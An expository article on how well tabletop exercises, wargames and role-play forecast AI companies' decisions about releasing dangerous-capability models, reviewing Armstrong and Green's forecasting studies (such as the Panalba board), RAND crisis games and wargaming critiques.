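# How well tabletop exercises predict AI companies' decisions about releasing dangerous capabilities

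## Exercises, release decisions and what counts as a correct prediction

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants, usually in assigned roles, decide how to respond to an invented scenario. Emergency planners use them to rehearse for disasters. Armed forces have played a more competitive version, the wargame, since the 1820s, and in recent years researchers have adapted both to artificial intelligence. In some of the AI exercises, players act as the leaders of an AI company or as government officials and decide what to do about a model with dangerous capabilities. People disagree about whether the players' decisions help predict what a real company would do.

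A panel of ten people might spend an afternoon with a dossier on a new model. The test results show that the model finds flaws in widely used software about as well as the best human experts, which would help both the people who repair such flaws and the people who exploit them. The panel discusses the results and votes to give the model only to vetted security teams. A company's leaders with the same results would also have a launch date, a rival who may ship something similar within weeks, and investors who expect revenue, whereas the panel's vote has no consequences for its members. If the leaders choose differently, they may have weighed the same facts differently, or they may have considered things that the dossier left out.

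### Tabletop exercises, wargames and review panels

Tabletop exercises vary a good deal. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, describes a basic tabletop in which a group works through a list of problems in a fixed scenario with a facilitator. In a more advanced tabletop, pre-scripted messages change the scenario during play.

A wargame is an exercise with opposing sides whose choices affect one another and the next turn. The wargaming handbook from NATO's Allied Command Transformation uses a somewhat looser definition, which requires human players who make decisions, friction (anything that gets in the players' way, such as an opponent, scarce money or missing information), and consequences that the players must then respond to. Scripted events can supply the friction, so a live opponent is optional.

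A simulated review panel is a group that plays the body deciding on a release, using a dossier of test results. The nearest match in the older forecasting literature is a study of a business decision unrelated to AI. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) had 170 university students, in 17 groups of ten, play the policy committee of a company called Zenith and choose among investment plans. Zenith was a disguised British Steel, which had faced the same decision, so Green could compare each group's choice with what the managers had done.

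In practice people use these words loosely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI developers racing towards very powerful systems. It calls the game a tabletop exercise, a strategic simulation game and, when discussing its limits, a wargame. Under the definitions above, the game is both a tabletop exercise and a wargame, because players have rivals who react to them. Our ten-person panel has no rivals unless the organisers write one into the script.

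### How a session runs

The organisers first write a scenario, which describes the situation when play begins, and role briefs, which tell each player who they are and what they want or know. In the software-flaws case, the chief executive's brief might include the launch date and the company's finances, while the head of security's brief might include a test result that nobody else has seen.

Green's procedure shows that this takes little equipment. He gave each student one role description and told them to adopt the role before reading about the situation. The students wore name badges and introduced themselves in character. The chairman of each Zenith committee called a meeting, and Green encouraged members to talk privately beforehand. Some groups had about half an hour and others an hour or more. At the end, each group matched its decision to an option on a printed list.

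Between turns, the organisers may give players new information, called injects. FEMA's examples are a written message, a simulated telephone call and a videotape. For an AI company, an inject might be news of a rival's launch, a leaked test result or a call from a government office. In an exercise without a live opponent, much of the outside pressure comes from injects, which the organisers choose. If they leave out a rival's launch, the players may look more cautious than they would have been had they faced one.

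After the players decide, someone has to work out the consequences, a step called adjudication. NATO lists four ways to do it: experts can rule on the outcome, the players can agree on one, a model or simulation can generate it, or fixed rules can determine it. The players then decide again in the new situation. A review panel can skip these steps and stop at the vote, as Green's committees did. That suits a forecaster who only wants to know the decision, but the players never face the simulated consequences of a bad one.

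The *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, prescribes a debriefing, or "hot wash", straight after play. Players and facilitators discuss whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well and what gaps they found. The organisers later write an after-action report on what happened and what they learned. In the US government's standard exercise programme, according to HSToday, this report covers strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions.

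None of those headings requires a forecast, which makes many exercises hard to score afterwards. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises at the research organisation RAND, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. It identifies the questions on which participants' recommendations depended, such as whether to restrict AI models or go after particular threat actors, and the capabilities that participants wanted government to build. These findings can help planners, but they don't show how often the participants would have been right about a real decision.

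### What a company decides, and who decides it

A release decision is a company's choice about who may use a new model and on what terms. Five options cover most of the ground:

- full release, to anyone who signs up or downloads the model;
- release with added safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests;
- limited release to vetted users, which Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that went to roughly 50 partners in April 2026 and, from June, to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026);
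- delay, as in November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, a step reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*;
- withholding, where the company decides not to offer the model to outsiders at all.

The boundaries between these release options are not sharp. A company can start with a few vetted users, widen access over some months and end close to full release. Anyone comparing a panel's choice with the company's therefore has to choose the comparison date in advance, or nearly any answer will be correct at some point.

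Many companies make release decisions under a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. In outline, the company first tests the model, ideally trying hard to bring out everything it can do. Staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. If the model has reached the threshold, the company puts those safeguards in place before release, and named people sign off.

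Safety policies differ in their details between companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards at deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, and conditions for halting deployment also in nine.

The differences matter a lot for the model that finds software flaws. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as a risk category and sets thresholds for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has a table of four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None covers hacking. Anthropic stresses that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, so the gap does not mean that the company ignores the risk. But a panel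 playing Anthropic's leaders would have to rely much more on its own judgement than one playing OpenAI's, which would have a written rule to apply.

An exercise can also be flawed from the start if its design misrepresents who signs off on a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. If their case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. A panel of safety experts given OpenAI's test results might reproduce the advisory group's recommendation exactly and still fail to predict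 the decision, because the leadership can overrule the group.

### Four meanings of "predict"

In the strictest sense, a prediction is correct only if it names the option the company chooses, such as limited release. Green scored his role-players this way, defining accuracy as the proportion of forecasts that matched the actual decision.

A forecaster can instead give probabilities, say 60% for limited release, 25% for delay and 15% for the rest. A single decision can hardly show these to be wrong. Checking whether outcomes given 60% happen about 60% of the time requires many decisions. Such forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. Exercises do not produce probabilities by themselves. If twelve of twenty panels choose limited release, an organiser may read that as 60%, but this assumes that the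 spread among panels matches the uncertainty about what the company will do. If all twenty panels lack the same piece of information, they can agree with one another and still be wrong.

Sometimes the useful prediction is whether a factor makes release more or less likely. Researchers can test the effect of competition by telling half the panels that a rival has launched a similar model, telling the other half nothing, and comparing their decisions. There is good reason to expect a difference, since companies' own policies take rivals into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed to make a strong safety case if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and drops that promise once it no longer believes it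 has a significant lead. An exercise could predict the direction of this effect correctly but get the rates wrong. If 80% of panels withhold the model when no rival is in sight and 50% do so after a rival's launch, while real companies withhold it in 20% and 5% of such cases, the players are far too cautious, but the exercise has correctly predicted that a rival's launch makes companies less likely to withhold a model.

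Finally, an exercise can reveal a problem that later occurs, even if it gets the decision wrong. The best-known cases are military. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France, which Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, too late to save France. The government reworked its plans, and in 1914 the army arrived in time.

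Grierson's game wrongly forecast who would win the first campaign, but it gave a very useful warning about shipping. According to the ministry, the forecast failed partly because people heeded that warning. The ministry wrote its handbook to promote wargaming, so its account deserves some skepticism, but the same problem arises whenever people act on what an exercise shows. If a company runs an exercise on its own release process and then changes the process, the exercise is no longer a good test of prediction, though it was probably still worth running.

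Admiral Nimitz said in 1950, in a remark the ministry also quotes, that US Navy officers had played the war with Japan so often and in so many ways before the Second World War that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. The remark, often taken as praise for the games' foresight, shows that they covered an impressive range of events, but it is not evidence of how well they predicted the likelihood of each one. If people play a war in enough different ways, most of what later happens will have turned up in some game, along with much that never happened.

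### Hit rate, chance level and base rate

When a forecast names an option, the simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that name the option the company chose. For example, if ten panels each forecast a release decision at a different company and six are right, the hit rate is 60%.

Whether the panels' 60% hit rate is good depends on what it is compared with. The chance level, or the hit rate expected from random picking, is 20% with five options, so the panels did three times as well as chance. But suppose that companies chose release with added safeguards in seven out of ten comparable past decisions. That 70% is the option's base rate, meaning how often companies have chosen it before. If the pattern holds, someone who predicts this option every time, without reading a single dossier, can expect a hit rate of about 70%, which is higher than the panels' rate.

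Both comparisons can be skewed, deliberately or by accident. Merging full release and release with added safeguards into one option raises the chance level from 20% to 25%, but it may raise the hit rate much more if most companies release in one form or the other. Base rates depend on which past decisions count as comparable, and there are few such decisions for models that find software flaws at expert level. Green, citing a review by the psychologist Hal Arkes, noted that experienced people often ignore base rates when they forecast without a formal method.

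Ten of the 17 Zenith committees picked the option that British Steel's managers had picked, a hit rate of 59% against a chance level of 33%. That is a respectable result, but all 17 groups were forecasting the same decision. The hit rate is some evidence of how reliably students playing that committee reach that answer, but much weaker evidence of how well they would predict another company's decision. Estimating that would require testing groups on more decisions, because even a hundred more groups forecasting this one would not help.

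### The two main views

Hardly anyone disputes that exercises can reveal problems. The quarrel is over whether they can also name the option or give the odds.

Some researchers think decisions can be forecast by having people act them out. Armstrong (2001) proposed this in *Role Playing*, as long as the role-play matches the real situation in key respects. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, reported that groups who acted out the parties to a conflict picked the actual decision 60% of the time, compared with 31% to 33% for people who only imagined themselves in the parties' positions and 28% for guessing.

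The other view, found in both military handbooks, is that exercises explore decisions and do not predict them. On this view, a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, because different players choose differently from the same starting point. Anyone who wants to know what is likely would therefore have to test the ideas from the game by other means.

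## The view that role-play forecasts decisions better than expert opinion

Armstrong and Green observe that people are bad at guessing how they would behave in a job they do not hold. Someone who plays the finance director has a duty to the company, colleagues to persuade and a meeting that ends in 45 minutes, and may argue for things they would reject in private. Real executives work under similar pressures, but someone who only reads about the decision and gives an opinion does not. Role-players may therefore reach the executives' decision even when no outside expert would have predicted it.

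There is decent evidence that roles change judgement. In his 2001 review, Armstrong cites an experiment in which people made substantially different forecasts from the same data, depending on whether the experimenters had called them cost analysts or market analysts. He also cites a role-played version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells people to give a stranger electric shocks. The role-play came much closer to the original result than a group of psychology students whom Milgram had asked for a prediction. In the original, 65% of people obeyed to the end, compared with 80% of the role-players and the 1% that the students predicted.

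The other half of the argument is that role-players interact. A forecaster working alone on a negotiation has to guess one side's offer, the other side's reply, and each later response until somebody gives in or walks out. A wrong guess early on makes all the later ones unreliable. Role-players don't have to guess, because they make the offers and respond to them. Armstrong therefore expects role-play to help most when two parties are in conflict over a large change, and less when one party decides alone or many parties are involved.

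Green reports that when the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator in 1999, a competitor, Contact Energy, had its own executives role-play the managers of the generating companies. The players' behaviour was so far from what the executives expected of the market that they ignored the result. One of Contact's general managers later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, but it suggests that role-play can produce a forecast that the same people would not have reached just by thinking about the question.

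### A board decides about a dangerous drug

In this research, the study closest to an AI release decision is Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), in which groups of seven people played the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, in August 1969. Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba brought in about $18 million a year, or 12% of the company's gross income in the United States. According to the case description, medical scientists estimated that Panalba caused 14 to 22 deaths a year that a competitor's drug would have prevented at about the same price. A panel of impartial scientists had unanimously recommended a ban, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to impose one.

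Each board had 45 minutes to choose one of five options:

- recall Panalba immediately and destroy it;
- stop production but sell the existing stock;
- stop advertising it but supply doctors who ask for it;
- keep marketing it until the ban takes effect;
- keep marketing it and take legal, political and other action to prevent the ban.

The real Upjohn chose the last option. It had a judge serve an injunction on the FDA and applied political pressure, but it still had to withdraw the drug from the American market in March 1970.

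Armstrong's players were management students and executives on training courses, and none of them had heard of Panalba. He told them to act as they themselves would in the role and did not mention maximising profit. None of the 57 boards in the control condition recalled the drug. About 79% chose to fight the ban, as Upjohn had, and the other 21% chose one of the three options between these.

Armstrong also gave the case to 71 faculty members, students and managers as a questionnaire, with no role and no meeting, and told them what Upjohn had done. 97% called Upjohn's decision socially irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it as chairman. Comparing that 2% with the 79% from role-play exaggerates role-play's advantage in forecasting, because the questionnaire asked people what they would do themselves. When Armstrong asked 64 people, mostly economists, to predict what Upjohn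 would do, 34% were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. By 1988 he had run 83 boards in the condition meant to match Upjohn's, of which 76% chose to fight the ban and still none chose a recall. The fair comparison is therefore 76% against 34%, which is still a large gap.

The players also misjudged how they would behave. Before the exercise, Armstrong asked 268 participants whether, as managers, they would serve the stockholders or everyone with a stake in the company. Three-quarters said everyone. When he asked them afterwards how they had behaved, their answers had moved towards the stockholders.

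Armstrong reports that Brief, Dukerich and Doran independently repeated the experiment in 1991. They asked 44 people to imagine that they sat on the board and to send in a vote for a meeting they could not attend, and 39% voted to take Panalba off the market. When people played the board together, no board withdrew the drug. If seven people with the first group's views had voted without discussion, a majority would have favoured withdrawal about a quarter of the time. This suggests that meeting as a group was part of the reason no board withdrew the drug, but Armstrong does not give the number of boards, and if there were only a handful, the result could be luck. The study replicates what role-players do in the Panalba case but does not test whether role-play would predict a different company's decision.

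### How the loss figures and role briefs shaped the result

Armstrong gave boards estimates, in millions of dollars, of what each option would cost. Some boards saw only the estimates for stockholders, and others saw all the estimates.

| Option | Stockholders | Customers | Employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall immediately | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Stop production | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
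| Stop promotion | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
| Continue until banned | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Fight the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

The customers' losses represent uncompensated deaths and illnesses. Compared with a recall, fighting the ban saves the stockholders $16 million and costs the customers $33.8 million. Armstrong made these numbers up because he wanted to make it obvious how extreme the case was, and because Upjohn had refused to answer his requests for information.

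The invention probably mattered less to the main result than one might expect, because telling a board how much harm its product does was not enough by itself to change its decision. Among the control boards, 30 saw only the financial figures and 24 also saw the losses to customers and employees. Boards with the fuller figures tended, if anything, to decide more irresponsibly, although the difference was not statistically significant.

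A different account of the board's duty did change the outcome. In one version, players read that the board had resolved in 1950 to represent the stockholders and maximise profits. In another, the resolution committed the board to consider employees, creditors, customers, suppliers and other stakeholders, and players saw the whole loss table. In a third, players also saw the whole table, and Armstrong gave four of the seven seats to representatives of employees, consumers, suppliers and the public.

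| Version | Boards | Fought the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, with no resolution | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Stockholder resolution | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Stakeholder resolution | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Seats for stakeholders | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Across the two stakeholder versions, 22% of the 116 boards fought the ban. Armstrong was pleased, since he wanted to find ways of making companies behave better. But the result is awkward for a forecaster, because a different paragraph in the role brief and three more columns of figures cut the share of boards that fought the ban from 76% to 23%. To forecast a real board's decision, the organiser must already know how its members understand their duty, which may be most of what the organiser hoped to learn. Anthropic, for example, has both investors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, so an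 organiser could write a plausible brief of either kind for its leaders.

The control briefs were also slanted. Three of the seven directors began with a favourable view of Panalba: the vice-chairman had launched it, another director thought that 13 years of use by doctors proved its value, and a third was a doctor who prescribed it. The president's brief is a bigger problem. Armstrong had taken the case from a published account of the dispute, and the brief included, as suggestions from colleagues, essentially the two things that Upjohn did, which were to get an injunction from a judge whom the president knew and to have a politician overrule the FDA. The background sheet also described lasting harm to the company's other products from bad publicity as "extremely unlikely", which removed a worry that most real boards would have.

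None of this can be the whole explanation, because boards with the stakeholder resolution had the same seven directors with the same leanings and the same tip about the judge, and fewer than a quarter of them chose to fight. But the tilt may well explain some of the 79%, and nobody knows how much.

The students and the directors may also not have faced the same problem. Armstrong (1980), in *The Case of the Detrimental Drug*, printed a statement from an Upjohn spokesman, who wrote that some thirty countries approved the drug for general use, that the FDA had been wrong, and that Upjohn would fight it in court again. The company had an obvious interest in saying this. But if its directors believed it in 1969, they thought they were defending a useful medicine, whereas the students had read that the drug killed people and offered no benefit that its substitutes did not. The students would then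 have picked the right option partly for the wrong reasons, which would make their success weaker evidence that the method will work in other cases.

### Forecasting conflicts between two sides

Nobody played the FDA in the Panalba role-play, but in most of the other cases in this research programme two sides met. In Armstrong's early studies, pairs of students read their roles for 20 minutes and then sat down at a table with their adversaries. Other students read the same case and gave an opinion. In one case, the electrical manufacturer Philco wanted a supermarket chain to join a scheme for selling appliances to the chain's customers, and the chain agreed. Students playing the supermarket chain accepted 75% of the time, but only 3% of those giving opinions expected the chain to accept. Across Panalba and four conflicts, role-play was right 56% of the time and opinion was right 16% of the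 time.

Armstrong forecast one of the five before it happened. In early 1982, the players' union in American football was about to demand 55% of the clubs' gross revenue. Six of ten role-plays ended in a strike, and on 8 July the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published Armstrong's prediction that the players would strike. They later went on strike for most of the regular season.

Green's 2002 study extended the work by adding game theorists, experts in the mathematical analysis of strategic choice, as a tougher comparison than students. Some readers objected that his conflicts might not suit game theory, so he added three of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports the combined results. "Simulated interaction" is Green and Armstrong's term for role-play in which the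 players act out the dealings between the parties and the forecaster takes the outcome as the prediction. "Unaided judgement" means reading the case and giving an opinion without a formal method. Each figure below is a hit rate in per cent.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to win state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
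| Football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Philco approaches a supermarket chain | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Zenith's managers choose an investment plan | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
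| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Green disguised the cases where he could, and gave the role-players, the game theorists and the students who only read the case the same description and list of options. Simulated interaction was the most accurate method in every row of the table, and the game theorists did no better than the students. The average gives each conflict equal weight, regardless of how many groups played it.

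The table understates how accurate role-play is when run properly, with several groups instead of one. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half using one description of the case and half using another, and more if the results disagree. The most common outcome among Green's role-play groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts, all except the museum sit-in. The game theorists' most common forecast was right for three.

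Few people expect role-play to forecast decisions better than experts do. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play with inexperienced players.

### Imagining a role, and looking for precedents

The benefit of role-play does not seem to come from knowing what each party wants, so reading the role briefs is unlikely to replace the exercise. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of students the roles from the supermarket and museum cases and asked them to discuss the situation from the decision-makers' point of view before predicting the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles.

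In the larger test of this "role thinking", Green and Armstrong found that people who only imagined the parties' positions did little better than guessing. The forecasts covered nine conflicts and came from 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. Green and Armstrong concluded that thinking hard about a conflict is not enough, presumably because nobody can hold a whole sequence of moves and counter-moves in mind. An AI workshop that asks participants what a chief executive would do, and collects their answers, is using role thinking, so the evidence for simulated interaction does not support its forecasts.

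In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 unaided forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts were only slightly more accurate, and those with long experience did no better than those with less.

Precedent helped more. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) proposed a method in which experts list similar past situations, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match each outcome to one of the available options. Someone else then derives the forecast from those ratings, so that the experts cannot adjust it to fit a hunch. Forty-one experts tried this on the eight conflicts and got 45% of 60 forecasts right, against about a third for experts without a formal method. This is well below the 62% for role-play, but the method needs no players. It does need comparable past decisions, and AI companies have made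 few so far.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 105 role-play forecasts in Green's 2005 table concern only eight decisions. The share of correct forecasts ranged from 29% to 90% across those decisions, so accuracy on a new case could be near either end. Green concedes that eight is a small sample and that he cannot show it to be representative. However, he shows that the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. If role-play and game theorists were equally accurate, role-play would have about a 0.4% chance of doing better on all eight decisions.

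A more worrying possibility is that the researchers chose unusual cases. Armstrong points out that people who study past decisions may pick the ones that would surprise an expert. In his own early results, opinion was right 16% of the time, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Forecasters who do worse than chance have probably been given cases with unexpected endings. In his reply to critics, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) checked whether role-play's advantage shrank on cases that unaided judges found easy. He found that it did not, since role-play cut the error rate by 48% on the three easiest cases and 50% on the three hardest. With only three cases in each group, this is mildly reassuring. Green's larger set is more reassuring because the students' opinions in it were slightly more accurate than chance.

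The lists of options helped everyone, and for six of the eight conflicts someone compiled the list after the outcome was known. An organiser forecasting a live decision has to write the list without knowing the outcome, and may leave out the option that the company eventually comes up with. The wording of the options also affects the scores. In the football case, Green offered three lengths of strike and counted only the longest as correct. Although 88% of the game theorists forecast a strike, they split evenly over its length and scored 29%. Armstrong's earlier account of the role-plays has a shorter list and reports only that 60% ended in a strike. An insurer was selling the players cover against a strike at the time, and mostly needed to know whether there would be one. On that question, the game theorists may have forecast better than the role-plays.

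Armstrong's enthusiasm for role-play is another reason for caution about the research. He told readers of Knowledge at Wharton that in a career going back to 1960 he had never seen a forecasting method bring such large improvements. He also thought Green's 2002 paper was very likely to offend reviewers. With the editor's permission, he therefore promised Green in advance that it would be published, provided that Green responded reasonably to substantive criticisms. Armstrong disclosed all this himself, and six reviewers did comment on the paper, but journals usually guard against enthusiasm by waiting for reviews before promising publication.

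Armstrong and Green have answers to the charge of bias. In the Panalba study, boards run by Armstrong decided no differently from boards run by 32 other people, and 90% of the players he surveyed could not guess what he was testing. Armstrong also argues that the design of Green's study favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, could take as long as they liked and knew that Green would publish their names. Green (2002) maintained in *Embroiled in a conflict* that his commentators' concerns did not threaten the conclusion. These are fair points, especially the one about the design of Green's study, but they do not replace a test by somebody with no stake in the answer. Armstrong called for one in 2002, preferably by a believer in game theory. Three years later, Green still could not find any comparison of the methods apart from his own and Armstrong's.

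Green's experts knew about game theory or conflicts in general, but none closely followed British Steel or the Dutch government. Armstrong himself thinks Avis executives can probably forecast what Hertz will do, as long as the change is within their experience. The equivalent experts for a release decision would be staff at a rival laboratory or a journalist who has covered the company for years, and these studies never compared role-play with forecasts from people like that.

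### When nobody plays the other side

Green left the Panalba case out of the 2005 table at Armstrong's suggestion, because the board in that case never met an opponent. In Green's 2002 study, which included Panalba, game theorists averaged 37% accuracy over six cases and role-players 64%. Without Panalba, the averages are 28% and 61%, which widens the gap from 27 to 33 percentage points.

On Panalba, the game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. This was the only case in which the game theorists did better, but they made just 19 forecasts, and two different answers would have reversed the result. It is safer to say that the two groups did about equally well. Even so, role-play's large advantage over experts had disappeared. Armstrong had a reasonable ground for excluding Panalba, because he had already written in 2001 that role-play works best when parties interact.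 But in the same review he had counted Panalba among role-play's five successes.

Green's explanation draws on the economist Herbert Gintis, who holds that people tend to act as self-interested calculators in anonymous dealings but often do not when face to face. Upjohn's board did not have to deal with patients face to face, so an expert who assumed the company would do whatever was most profitable predicted its decision correctly without role-play.

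A simulated review panel that reads a dossier on an AI model and votes has the same structure as the Panalba role-play. It leaves out the people the model might harm, and usually the rival and the regulator too. The Panalba evidence suggests that such a panel would forecast better than casual opinion but no better than an analyst who asks which option makes the company the most money. The analyst's forecast also wouldn't depend on how the role briefs were worded.

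Unlike Panalba, the Zenith case, a disguised version of British Steel, favours role-play. Role-players were right 59% of the time and game theorists 22%, even though Zenith's committee members all worked for one company and met no outside party. The difference from Panalba may be that Zenith's managers wanted different things and could lobby one another before the meeting, whereas Upjohn's directors shared a purpose. A head of security who wants to hold a model back and a head of product who has promised it to customers are more like Zenith's managers. So a panel whose members have conflicting briefs and time to talk in private would probably forecast better than ten safety experts who all assess the same dossier. This explanation is a guess, since there is only one case on each side.

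An organiser could also add live players for the rival, the government and the investors, which would make the exercise a wargame. However, Armstrong favours two parties, and his one example with many parties was no more accurate than opinion polls. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University have staged a mock convention to pick the presidential candidate of the party out of office, with players for the states, interest groups and politicians. Through 1984, they named the right candidate 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests that had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times.

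## The view that exercises explore decisions but do not predict them

Armstrong and Green run a role-play several times and take the most common decision as their forecast. Most professional wargamers would not make that forecast, because they think a game can show why people might make a decision and how it might go wrong, but not that anyone will make it.

Rubel (2006) sets out the reasoning in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, counts knowledge as valid if it helps somebody solve a problem. An officer who learns from a game that a fleet needs island bases to cross the Pacific will plan better, and Rubel accepts that such knowledge is predictive to that extent. But thousands of small accidents also affect a war, so a sound decision can still end in defeat. Rubel concludes that a game can never truly predict. Its results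 are "indicative", meaning that they point to possibilities and likely causes, and somebody still has to judge whether these apply.

On this view, games suit poorly understood problems. A navy that knows the odds of finding a submarine in each patch of ocean can calculate where to search. It needs a game when nobody is sure which factors matter, or what the people in charge believe and value. A company's first decision about a new dangerous capability is probably such a problem, and a game's answers will be no more reliable than the organisers' understanding of it.

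Organisers also tend to run a wargame only once. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force (the enemy) badly beat a larger Blue fleet because Red rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The odds of that are about 3 in 10,000, so anyone who saw only that game saw a result that came mostly from luck. One forceful member of a review panel could similarly skew the result of a single exercise.

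Armstrong's advice to hold about ten sessions partly answers this objection. Rubel warns against counting how often something happens across different games, because their organisers may have had different aims. If a type of ship sinks in two games, it may be vulnerable, or the umpires in one game may have sunk it to see how the players would report the loss. But he accepts that many runs of one simple game can produce valid statistics, at least about how people command and communicate. Green's method of giving the same case to many groups is much closer to repeating one game than to counting across different ones.

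Some findings from tabletop exercises are useful even if the scenario never happens. In one homeland-security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help rather than wait for it to arrive. An AI company could similarly find out in an afternoon that nobody knows who has the authority to halt a launch.

### How the organisers shape the result

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes rival Cold War games that two divisions of RAND, one of mathematicians and one of social scientists, created in the early 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. This difference may be due as much to the players as to the design of the games.

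Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, describe three later RAND games about crises in Europe and state that the games "do not serve predictive purposes". A Blue team played the United States, a Red team played the Soviet Union, and a Control team ran the game and played most other countries. In the third game, Control told Blue that an important country had not answered a diplomatic note, and told Red that the same country was wavering in its loyalties. Blue took steps it might not otherwise have taken, and Red signalled that it was ready to yield. Control then changed the country's behaviour to keep the game going, and only this change made both teams' readings of the country wrong.

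The rules also pushed the teams towards escalation. Red and Blue could send each other only formal notes and hot-line messages, which Control screened, and their ambassadors could not talk in private. A note without a military move tended to look weak, so the teams added military moves. Similarly, if a review panel in an exercise cannot call the government or ask the engineers for another week of tests, it may choose between releasing and withholding a model when real leaders would have delayed the decision.

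Rubel is especially wary of games in which umpires decide outcomes without fixed rules. The umpires sometimes start from the situation the organisers need next and work out how the players could have got there. He argues that such a game can expose defects in a plan but cannot show who would win. In a Naval War College game in 2000, a small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made fast, aggressive decisions. The commanders struck first and won decisively, and the official report praised the speed of their networked command. Rubel, who had watched the leadership group, thought its play was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. An AI exercise would have the same flaw if its organisers played the company's board and approved every release within minutes.

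### What Levine and Schelling disagreed about

In drafts circulated through RAND's internal mail in 1964, Robert Levine criticized crisis games, and William Jones and the economist Thomas Schelling defended them (*Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007). Levine had taken part in the European games, and Jones had designed their procedures. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) republished the exchange because Levine thought the issues still mattered.

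Levine feared that playing out a plausible scenario would make it seem probable, since the players never experience the alternatives. He complained of "ersatz history", invented events far removed from the present, and "ersatz people", players who differ from the leaders they represent. He also expected readers to treat a game's results as evidence even when they had no value as evidence, particularly if the report read like a policy conclusion. Levine went further than the usual disclaimer that games do not predict, because he also doubted that the ideas they produce are worth testing.

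Jones replied that an organiser could start from current news and add only future equipment. He expected the disputes between Israel and its neighbours, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, to last for years, and they did. He admitted that the method was imperfect but knew of none he trusted more. It works less well for AI, where the equipment changes every few months.

Schelling's defence of games depends on their having an opponent. He defined a game as having at least two centres of decision, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. Without these conditions, one side could not misread a threat or see a concession where none was intended. He compared designing a signal to drawing a picture with a hidden face. The artist already knows where the face is, so has to show the picture to somebody else to judge how hard it is to find. In a later essay, quoted in *Thomas Schelling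 a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), he wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

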